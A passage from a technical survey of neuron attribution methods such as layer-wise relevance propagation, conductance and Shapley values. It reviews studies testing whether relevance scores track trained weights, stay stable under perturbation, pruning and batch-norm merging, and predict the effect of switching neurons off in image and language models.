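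Conductances in a layer add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so none of this difference is assigned to biases. However, each neuron's conductance depends on the path taken from the baseline to the input. If both neurons in the first two-neuron network rise together from 0 to 1, the ReLU is active for the second half of the path and each neuron gets 0.5. If neuron 1 rises before neuron 2, neuron 1 gets 0 and neuron 2 gets 1. In the second network, the same order gives 1 to neuron 1 and 0 to neuron 2. Averaging a neuron's conductance over both orders gives its Shapley value.

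Shrikumar and colleagues also compared conductance with DeepLIFT, an older method that replaces the slope of each non-linearity with its average slope between a reference and the actual value. They found that DeepLIFT was faster and performed well empirically but lacked conductance's theoretical properties. DeepLIFT matches the ε-rule if the reference is zero, the network has no biases and its non-linearities give zero for zero. The two methods differ when the network has biases. In the first two-neuron network, the ReLU's input is −1 at the reference and 1 at the actual activations. Its output rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5, and DeepLIFT gives each neuron 0.5 where the basic rule gives 1.

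Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the slope $\partial f/\partial a_j$ over a chosen distribution of inputs, without multiplying by the activation. An inactive neuron can therefore have a large influence if a small increase in its activation would raise the score, even though its relevance and the effect of ablating it to zero are both 0. For a single input to a ReLU network, multiplying internal influence by the activation gives the neuron's relevance under the basic rule.

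Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2020, treats neurons as the players of a cooperative game. The value of a group of neurons is the network's performance when only that group is working, and each neuron's score is its Shapley value. This accounts for interactions in groups of any size, including the redundant pair that single ablations miss. But $n$ neurons form $2^n$ groups, so in practice one can only estimate the scores from a sample of groups. Neuron Shapley also scores neurons by their contribution to performance over a dataset, while LRP scores them for one output. The table therefore applies Shapley values to the single output $y$. For conductance, it uses a straight path from zero.

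| Measure | Both needed, $u = (1, 1)$ | Either suffices, $u = (1, 1)$ | First network, $u = (2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Basic rule | 1, 1 (bias −1) | 0, 0 (bias 1) | 2, 1 (bias −1) |
| Internal influence at this input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| α1β0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| Conductance | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |

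Someone who wants to delete one neuron from a finished network needs its ablation effect, but deleting many requires knowing the effect of removing them as a group. In the second network, the basic rule and single ablations both give each neuron a score of 0, which would be a bad guide to deleting the pair. The α1β0 scores would at least indicate that the pair contributes to the output.

### Backward methods as games

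*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and the α-β family in the same way, by treating the backward pass as a game between two players that starts at the network's output and moves down through the layers. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when play crosses a negative weight. The players' best strategies produce a distribution over routes through the network. A neuron's score is the total weight this distribution gives to routes that reach the neuron on one player's turn, minus the total for routes that reach it on the other's.

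In one version of the game, the weights alone determine where play goes next, and the score is the gradient. In another, the players choose the next neuron themselves and get a bonus for spreading their choices. At the standard setting, they choose each lower neuron in proportion to its contribution, and the score times the output is the relevance under the α-β rule. A route can end early at a bias or at $\varepsilon$, which also explains why these terms absorb relevance. The game covers the whole family of rules, including α2β1, which deep Taylor decomposition leaves out. The exact results hold for ReLU networks, and for attention only when the attention weights are frozen.

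In these games, the players choose routes through a network whose activations stay fixed, whereas in the game behind Shapley values, the players are inputs or neurons that join groups, and the score depends on what each group achieves. According to the paper, the architecture alone does not determine one game, so the theory does not identify a best rule. Changing the players' preferences gives new rules with different strengths. On an image transformer, one such change raised the agreement of heatmaps with object outlines from 0.509 to 0.711, but worsened the score from 6.97 to 7.48 on a test that removes pixels in order of relevance, where lower is better. These figures are for pixels, not hidden neurons.

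For α1β0, the game reduces to a random walk that starts at the output and moves to lower neurons with probability proportional to their positive contributions. A neuron's relevance is the output times the probability that the walk visits it, so its "share of the output" is literally the share of walks that pass through it. In both two-neuron networks, half of the walks pass through each neuron. In the network where either neuron suffices, deleting one sends all the walks through the other, and the output stays at 1. Deleting one where both are needed reduces the output to 0, so no walks remain.

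## Tests of whether relevance depends on the trained weights and stays stable

In the small networks of the previous section, one can compare relevance with ablation exactly. For large networks, researchers have more often tested two weaker requirements. A neuron's relevance should depend on what the network has learned, and it should not change for reasons unrelated to the neuron's role. Most of these tests evaluated pixel heatmaps, so they apply to hidden neurons only where the same reasoning holds.

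### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after each step. They then randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they exceeded 95 percent training accuracy, and compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

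Heatmaps from the plain gradient changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same heatmap however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network, but not LRP itself. On Inception v3, a large image classifier, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the gradient-times-input maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

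These scores are for pixels, but the formula $R_j = a_j c_j$ suggests what would happen to a hidden neuron. Randomizing the weights above the neuron changes its coefficient but not its activation. After a ReLU the activation is never negative, so the sign of the relevance comes from the coefficient. A ranking by absolute relevance therefore keeps some of the order of the activations even when all the weights above the layer are random, which overstates how stable the relevance is.

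### Convergence under positive-only rules

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested LRP itself and traced its failures to a property of matrix products. For a given input, each backward step multiplies the relevances of one layer by a matrix $V$ that holds the fractions $v_{jk}$. The relevances in layer $l$ of a network with $n$ layers are therefore

$$R^{(l)} = V_l\, V_{l+1} \cdots V_{n-1}\, R^{(n)},$$

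where $R^{(n)}$ contains the logit being explained and a zero for every other class. The class enters only through this last vector.

Under α1β0 no fraction is negative. Multiplying one such matrix by another replaces its columns with positive mixtures of them, so the columns point in more and more similar directions. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the product approaches a matrix of rank one, which one can write as $c\,\gamma^\top$ with two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Then

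$$R^{(l)} \approx c\,\big(\gamma^\top R^{(n)}\big),$$

and the bracket is a single number. Explaining "dog" instead of "cat" multiplies every relevance in the layer by the same factor, and if that factor is positive the ranking of the neurons stays as it was.

A chain of layers with two neurons each shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that in every layer the first upper neuron sends 70 percent of its relevance to the first lower neuron, and the second upper neuron sends 40 percent. If all relevance starts on the first neuron, the first lower neuron holds 0.7 after one step, 0.61 after two and 0.583 after three. If it all starts on the second, the first lower neuron holds 0.4, 0.52 and 0.556. Each step multiplies the gap between the two cases by $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. In the random walk that describes α1β0, the position therefore depends less and less on the logit where the walk began. Negative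 shares can prevent this. If the first neuron sent 150 percent and the second −50 percent, the gap would double at every step.

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in real networks. They ran the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and compared the two results in each layer, including the hidden units, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same direction. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, and in convolutional layers they compared the filters at each image position separately. On the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 under α1β0 and α2β1. Even in a six-layer network, the median under α1β0 was above 0.999999. The basic rule did not converge. A rule with much larger negative portions, α5β4, converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably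 on ResNet-50, and large values of α and β made the heatmaps noisy.

The methods split the same way when Sixt and colleagues compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random other class. Structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

Mixing rules by layer type only postpones the convergence. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and an α-β rule below them, heatmaps change when the weights are randomized, but the convergence starts at the first layer with the α-β rule. The upper layers can still determine how much relevance each region of the image receives, but they have little effect on how that relevance is distributed among the early filters within a region. Mixing rules did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected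 layer.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, found a similar contrast on VGG-16. The similarity between heatmaps for different classes was 1.00 with α1β0 and 0.57 with a mixture of the ε-rule and α1β0. They also tried 2,592 configurations of the γ-rule on VGG-13 and found that sensitivity to the class depended mostly on the value of γ in the fully connected layers. Those layers lie above all the convolutional filters, so their rules also affect the filters' scores.

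One test at hidden layers looks more favourable to LRP. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, put four images into one grid and measured how much of the positive relevance for a class fell on the image that shows it. LRP with the ε-rule and α1β0 did well at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. But this test scores positions, not individual filters, so LRP can pass it even if it divides the relevance at each position among the filters in the same way for every class.

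### The case against randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that these tests are unsuitable for ranking methods. They start by noting that the output of several LRP variants changes little when the weights are randomized, yet these variants are clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at identifying image patches whose blurring lowers the classifier's score.

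Part of the explanation is that the similarity score rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so they look maximally different and pass the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them to pass.

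Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's computation intact, and a faithful explanation should reflect what remains. A pixel that the lower layers do not respond to stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers compute. Skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still correlated, and the relevance that passed through the skip connection hardly changed.

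Their last argument is that strongly active hidden neurons tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose two groups of neurons, equal in size, feed one unit through random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, their theorem implies at most a 3 percent chance that the second group contributes more.

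This is a fair defence of LRP, since a strongly active neuron does contribute a lot to the randomised network's output. But if a neuron's relevance survives randomisation because its activation is large, the relevance adds little to what the activation already shows. To find out which active neurons the trained upper layers use, one needs the part of the score that changes under randomisation.

Binder and colleagues agree that random weights should change an explanation, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. Their objections mostly do not apply to the rank-one result, because the cosine measurement keeps the trained weights and does not use SSIM. The gradient, which gives the exact effect of a very small change in a neuron, does not converge, so early neurons affect the cat and dog logits differently. This counts against the possible reply that cats and dogs depend on the same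 early neurons.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets modified backpropagation methods more leniently, as showing what information from the input the network used rather than scoring the inputs. That may justify using their heatmaps, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rank neurons.

For hidden neurons, the problem depends on the rule and on the distance from the output. Only one matrix separates the last hidden layer from the logits, and α1β0 divides each logit across that layer according to the class's own weights. When α1β0 is the only rule used, the average relevance of a filter in an early layer differs between "cat" and "dog" mainly because cat and dog images activate the network differently, and hardly at all because of the logit being explained. The ε-rule keeps negative fractions, so the theorem does not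 apply to language models explained with it. Sixt and colleagues did not test transformers.

### Small changes to the input

An explanation can also fail by changing too easily. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images almost invisibly so that a classifier gave the same output but the heatmap turned into one of their choosing. For an image $x$ with network output $g(x)$ and heatmap $h(x)$, and a target heatmap $h^t$, they searched for an image $x'$ that makes

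$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \lambda\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

as small as possible. A ReLU has no useful second derivative, so during the search they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the softplus, and afterwards checked the result on the original network.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods for VGG-16, using 100 images for each. One method was LRP with the α1β0 rule in every layer but the first. In one example, the attack gave a picture of a dog the heatmap of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

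Dombrowski and colleagues evaluated only heatmaps, but the relevance of the first hidden layer very probably changes too. A nearly invisible change to the pixels barely alters the fractions by which that layer divides its relevance among them, so if the heatmap changes completely, the layer's relevance must have changed as well. It is unknown how far up the network this change extends.

The same attack works on the gradient, so the rule is not the only cause of the weakness. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute it to the sharp bends in a ReLU network's output surface. For the normalised gradient of a softplus network, they prove that the change in the explanation is at most proportional to the sharpness of the softplus and to the distance between the two images along the surface of equal output. Replacing each ReLU with a softer softplus when computing the explanation restored the original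 heatmaps for both the gradient and LRP, although the proof covers only the gradient.

Whoever trains a network can manipulate its explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that real data occupy only a thin part of the input space, and that the trainer can choose the network's slopes in directions leading out of that part without changing any output on the data. Such attacks matter mainly when someone has a motive to mislead, and they do not show how much relevance varies between ordinary images.

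### Different implementations of the same function

Two networks can compute the same output for every input and still give different relevances. The usual example is batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each unit, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned factor $w_{\mathrm{BN}}$ and constant $b_{\mathrm{BN}}$. After training, all of these numbers are fixed, so one can merge the layer into the convolution before it. If the convolution has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the merged ones are

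$$w' = \frac{w_{\mathrm{BN}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{w_{\mathrm{BN}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + b_{\mathrm{BN}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ a small stabilising number.

Merging a normalisation layer into the preceding weights can change which neuron receives relevance. Suppose two neurons with activation 1 feed a unit through weights 2 and −1, and the normalisation multiplies the result by −1 and adds 3. The output is $-1 \cdot (2 - 1) + 3 = 2$. If LRP passes relevance straight through the normalisation and then applies α1β0, the first neuron receives all 2 and the second receives nothing. After merging, the weights are −2 and 1 and the bias is 3, so the first neuron receives nothing, the second receives 0.5 and the bias receives 1.5. Removing the first neuron raises the output to 4 and removing the second lowers it to 1, so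 the merged version at least credits the neuron that increases the output. If the basic rule treats the normalisation as a linear layer, it gives the neurons −2 and 1 in both versions, which match the ablation effects exactly.

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed merging before applying LRP, and toolboxes now offer it. Pahde and colleagues measured the effect on heatmaps. The table shows how far the classifier's score fell as they blurred the regions with the highest relevance, so higher values are better. The mixture combines the ε-rule and α1β0.

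| Network | α1β0, before → after merging | Mixture, before → after merging |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

The gain is large only for DenseNet-121, and a third configuration, based on α2β1, worsened from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0. The example shows that merging can reorder hidden neurons, but none of these studies measured how it does so.

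Batch normalisation is only one source of the problem. Rao and colleagues note that one could rebuild a network so that relevance reaches regions with no influence on the output. A neuron without such influence can also receive relevance. For example, a neuron with activation 1 might feed two identical units of value 1, which enter the output with weights 1 and −1, while another neuron contributes 2, so the output is 2. The first neuron's effects cancel, so removing it doesn't change the output. The basic rule gives it $1 - 1 = 0$, but α1β0 gives it $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$, a third of the output.

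### Explanations after pruning

Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, pruned networks by removing only the least important neurons and found that the explanations changed dramatically, although predictive performance stayed about the same. This finding is about which input features popular explanation methods in general mark as crucial, so it is weak evidence about the relevance of the remaining neurons.

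Later studies using other methods support the same conclusion. In medical imaging, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that aggressive pruning by weight size largely preserved the activations, but the class-specific gradients collapsed in the hidden layer the explanation relied on. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers from two language models and found that the faithfulness of explanations could fluctuate much more than accuracy. LRP relevance is also an activation times a coefficient from the layers above, so it could change in the same way, though neither result is about LRP.

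Such a change is not necessarily an error. In the two-neuron network where either neuron suffices, deleting one raises the other's relevance from 0.5 to 1 under α1β0 and from 0 to 1 under the basic rule. Both increases are correct because the remaining neuron has become necessary. The remaining neurons' roles can change even when accuracy is stable, so a ranking computed before pruning may be out of date afterwards.

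### How fast averages settle

Averaging over many inputs should make relevance less erratic. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculate how many inputs this takes. They consider $m$ randomly altered copies of one image, with changed colours or added noise. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a score always lies in a range of width $r$, its average over $m$ independent copies differs from the true mean by at most

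$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for LRP and for gradients alike, so the difference between methods lies in $r$.

For the gradient, their bound on $r$ grows with the size of the network's weights. For the α-β family it does not depend on the weights at all. If the backward pass starts from 1, α1β0 gives $r = 1$ at any depth, since no neuron can receive more than the whole. For β above zero and a network of $n$ layers, the bound is

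$$r = 2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1},$$

which for α2β1 and 16 layers is about 3 billion and hence useless in practice. The bounds also hold for hidden layers and are tighter near the output. One layer below it, the positive relevances under α2β1 add up to at most 2.

Even for α1β0, the formula gives only a modest guarantee. Estimating one neuron's mean relevance to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence requires 185 inputs. But in a layer of 1,000 neurons the average share is only 0.001, and estimating the mean to within that amount would require about 1.8 million inputs. These are worst-case figures, and real scores may stabilize with far fewer inputs. The formula also applies to independently drawn reference samples, but it does not establish whether the same neurons would rank highest each time. The pruning experiments address that question.

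The γ-rule has its own bound, which holds only when γ is greater than 1 and large enough to outweigh the negative contributions. The bound therefore does not cover 0.25, which Rao and colleagues describe as the common choice.

Binder and colleagues suggest that LRP scores change so little under randomisation because they don't depend on the size of the weights. That seems too strong, because limiting the size of the scores doesn't prevent relevance from moving between neurons within that limit. The rank-one argument addresses that movement directly.

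They also compared averages of input attributions over separate sets of altered images, using three networks and 1,000 images. On ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per set, the typical distance between two averages was 447 times larger for the squared gradient than for α1β0, mostly because the two methods have different scales. After they scaled every average to the same length, the factor fell to 2.2, and with α2β1 in place of α1β0 the advantage disappeared. The smaller factor is more relevant to ranking neurons, since a ranking does not depend on overall scale, but the experiment did not score hidden neurons.

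## Single predictions: switching relevant neurons off and on

The most direct way to test whether relevance measures a neuron's importance is to examine one prediction at a time. An experimenter ranks the neurons by their relevance for that prediction, switches some off or increases their activation, and observes how the output changes. If relevance measures importance, switching off the top-ranked neurons should change the output more than switching off neurons chosen by a simpler method, such as at random or by activation.

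### The ice bear in Phi-1.5

In the paper that introduced AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and it predicted "Arctic". They then used AttnLRP to rank the MLP neurons by their relevance to this prediction. Apart from the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle of the network, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

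To find out what this neuron does, they first searched a set of Wikipedia summaries for the sentences that activated it most strongly. These sentences were about cold. They also ran LRP from the neuron's activation, instead of from a logit, to see which tokens in each sentence had activated it.

They then looked at its output weights. An MLP neuron always writes to the running vector in the same direction, and only the strength varies. If $w_j$ is the neuron's row in the second weight matrix and $u_v$ is the vector with which the last layer scores word $v$, the neuron adds roughly

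$$a_j\,(u_v \cdot w_j)$$

to the logit of $v$, leaving aside normalisation and the layers in between. For neuron 3948, the words that gain most concern ice, cold places, winter sports and animals of cold regions.

For a second prompt, "Children love to eat sugar and", the model predicted "sweets". The most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, whose output weights favour words for candy, temptation and sweetness. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off neuron 3948, strongly amplified neuron 5687, and prompted the model with "Ice bears live in the". It continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". They associate a third neuron, 4104 in layer 17, with dryness, thirst and sand, and amplifying it changed the answer to "desert".

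### Chosen examples and missing controls

These cases are good evidence that a single neuron in this model can change how a sentence continues, and that its output weights predict the change. They are much weaker evidence that relevance measures a neuron's importance. By the formula above, amplifying neuron 5687 tenfold multiplies its direct push towards candy words by ten, regardless of its relevance for the original prompt. That relevance was presumably low, since the prompt was a question about ice bears. So the most striking example probably uses a neuron that LRP would not have picked for this prediction.

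Switching off neuron 3948 tests its relevance, but the candy-store sentence combines this with the amplification. A cleaner test would be to switch off neuron 3948 alone and compare the fall in the logit of "Arctic" with the neuron's relevance. It would also need many prompts, chosen before seeing the results.

The fall would then need to be compared with the effect of changing other neurons. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) always changes the same number of random neurons in the same way, because any modest disturbance might alter a model's score. For the ice bear, one should also switch off the neuron in layer 17 with the highest activation. If choosing by activation alone finds equally influential neurons, the backward pass has added nothing. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons whose removal makes a language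 model collapse. As controls, it removes random neurons from the same kind of weight matrix and neurons with unusually large weights. It also counts how many random neurons must be removed before the damage is comparable.

A single random set is not enough for comparison, however. In the experiments of *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the effects of removing random sets varied widely because a few sets included neurons that the whole model depended on. Only eight of 16 deliberately chosen sets did more damage to the fully trained model when removed than any of 320 random sets.

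Strong amplification can also damage the model overall. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that steering activations gave precise control over the intended concept but greatly raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Changing only activations within the concept's usual range affected the concept similarly, with much lower perplexity. Tests that amplify neurons should therefore include a check that the model still handles unrelated text.

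### Why the token benchmarks are indirect evidence

AttnLRP's main benchmark scores come from a different experiment, in which Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. On Wikipedia text with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers, came second with 9.79. The LRP variant with frozen attention scored 7.85, and a random order scored about zero.

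The token results are weak evidence about how well a method scores neurons. Attention rollout, the runner-up, came close to AttnLRP even though it gives MLP neurons no scores. A method can also find the right tokens while dividing relevance wrongly among the neurons. If two neurons both take input only from the word "ice", moving relevance from one to the other leaves the score of "ice" unchanged. The token results still make it less likely that AttnLRP's hidden scores are badly wrong overall, because relevance has to pass through the hidden layers to reach the tokens.

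### Relevance through one chosen filter

The ice-bear study selected its neuron by relevance but inferred the neuron's meaning from the sentences that activated it most. Largely the same group had earlier questioned inferring meaning from the strongest activations. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that an image can activate a filter strongly without the network making much use of that filter.

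Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), starts like ordinary LRP. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero and then continues down to the pixels. For a chosen filter $c$, the messages become

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\,\delta_{kc}\,R_k,$$

where $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 if $k$ belongs to the filter and 0 otherwise. The same works for single neurons. In the small network of the first section, the conditional scores of neuron $p$ under the basic rule are simply the messages of 2 and −1 that it receives from neurons 1 and 2.

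The ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a woodpecker mainly highlights the head. CRP separates two filters for features on the head, red spots and black eyes, from two filters for dots on the body, and shows that the dotted texture is the most relevant feature. CRP adds information about where in the image each filter's relevance comes from, without changing the relevance itself.

Relevance maximization, the second half of the proposal, illustrates a filter with the images for which it has the highest relevance for a given class, rather than the usual choice of images with the highest activation summed over positions. In the image classifier VGG-16, one filter appeared to detect white strokes in the images chosen by activation. The images chosen by relevance showed that the network uses it mainly for written characters, often watermarks.

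CRP also did well in a test where people had to say whether a classifier relied on a black border around the image. Each explanation method was shown to 25 people. Those who saw CRP with relevance-based examples recognised 89 percent of the cases where the border mattered and 73 percent of those where it didn't. Those who saw Grad-CAM, the next best method, recognised 75 and 53 percent.

In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) object that such conditional scores are defined only by a procedure, which doesn't guarantee that they are comparable between layers. They instead assign relevance to walks, each of which passes through one neuron per layer, so that the relevances of all walks sum to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is then the total for all walks through it. In the small network, the walks through both $p$ and neuron 1 have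 $2/6$ of the relevance and those through neuron 1 have $6/6$, so a third of neuron 1's relevance passes through $p$. This matches the third of neuron 1's activation that $p$ supplies. Comparability matters when ranking neurons from several layers in one list, but even a well-defined share of the relevance can differ from the effect of removal.

### Active filters with little relevance

Four filters in a late layer of VGG-16 illustrate how far activation and relevance can diverge. All four respond to buttons or keys, and on a picture of a remote control or a laptop they are active in partly the same places. Someone who grouped filters by activation might merge them. Achtibat and colleagues computed their relevance for the correct class of each picture:

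| Filter | What its examples show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | a mixture of round and square keys | none | none or slightly negative |

Filter 446 is highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". All of this fits the formula $R_j = a_j c_j$, because the activations $a_j$ are similar while the class-dependent coefficients $c_j$ differ. One could check the signs by switching off filter 94 on a laptop picture, which should raise the laptop logit.

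In another case, the group did switch filters off. The network classified a picture as a safe, and part of the relevance lay on a watermark across the middle. The group set the 20 filters with the most relevance in that region to zero, one after another. These filters had helped the prediction, but the network could recognise the safe without them. Part of an image can therefore have high relevance even when the rest of the image is enough for the right answer.

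Some of these filters also have legitimate uses. The filter for characters has high relevance for several other classes whose pictures carry watermarks, but it also helps to detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Achtibat and colleagues therefore warn against deleting it from the network. A neuron's relevance on one picture does not reliably indicate how removing it would affect predictions on other pictures.

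### Removing filters in order of relevance

*A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) describes an interactive tool for removing neurons. Users choose a layer of VGG-16, look at its neurons' relevance, remove some of them and compare the new prediction with the old one. This helps users choose between propagation rules, but results from hand-picked neurons are hard to generalise. A proper test requires removing neurons in order of relevance and repeating this for many predictions.

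Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They used two networks that outline objects (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two that draw boxes around them (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6). For one predicted object, they summed each filter's relevance over all positions, then set the filters of a layer to zero, most relevant first. After each step they measured the change in the object's logit, or in the average logit of its outline. They also did the reverse, starting with every filter in the layer at zero and restoring the most relevant first.

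They repeated this in several layers for 100 random predictions and averaged the areas between the curves and the starting level. In the table, the first number is for removal and the second for restoration. Higher numbers are better, but their scales are not comparable across networks.

| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
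| γ-rule | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| α1β0 | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Largest activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

All three LRP rules beat both activation rankings on every network, whether neurons were switched off or on. For switching off, the γ-rule scored between 32 and 62 percent higher than the better activation ranking. This is the clearest evidence so far that relevance adds something to activation for individual predictions. Part of the gap may come from the task, because these images often contain several objects and a filter's activation is the same whichever object is being explained. Activation might do better on images with a single object.

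The comparison with the gradient is much closer. The gradient did better in both tests on DeepLabV3+ and in the restoration test on UNet, while LRP did better on the YOLO networks. The gradient's better results are a little surprising, because it doesn't account for how active a filter is, and removing an inactive filter does nothing. In a ReLU network, the ε-rule with a small $\varepsilon$ is close to gradient times activation, so multiplying by the activation seems not to have helped on UNet and DeepLabV3+.

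Dreyer and colleagues observe that ranking filters by the gradient or the ε-rule often gives the steepest change when the first filters are removed, but that the γ-rule and α1β0 often do better once many are gone. This fits the earlier example, where α1β0 assigns relevance to the two redundant neurons but the basic rule does not.

These curves test the order of the filters, not the size of each score. They also don't imply that a prediction depends on only a few filters. With the γ-rule, 18 to 42 percent of a layer's filters were needed to cover 80 percent of the relevance, depending on the network. With the largest activation, 44 to 68 percent were needed.

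### Dogs and frisbees

In the same study, Dreyer and colleagues noticed that filters for dogs had high relevance when YOLOv6 detected a frisbee, so they set these filters to zero. The frisbee logit fell by about 6 percent in pictures with a dog and did not change significantly in pictures without one. The pictures without a dog serve as a control, because general damage to the network would have lowered the logit there too.

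In one picture, painting over the dog made the network miss the frisbee entirely. Removing the dog changes every filter that responds to it, and perhaps some that respond to the surroundings, so a larger effect is to be expected.

They repeated the test with people and surfboards. Zeroing the person filters affected surfboard detections more than zeroing the surfboard filters affected person detections, and in some pictures removing three background filters made the network miss the board. In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard, so one would expect the first effect to be larger if relevance had found filters that the network uses.

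### Larger tests in language models

Recent tests in language models mostly average relevance over many texts before removing anything, so they are less direct evidence about single predictions. But they have the controls that the ice-bear example lacks.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) scored the rows of the weight matrices in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each row produces one output value of a linear layer. Zeroing a row that feeds an MLP neuron switches that neuron off, but other rows belong to attention or write to the running vector. The team ranked all of a model's rows in one list, set 30 percent of them to zero and measured perplexity (lower is better). The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and its last column gives the rank correlation between scores from 8 and from 128 text samples.

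| Ranking by | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 830 | 8.3 million | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.4 million | 0.965 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
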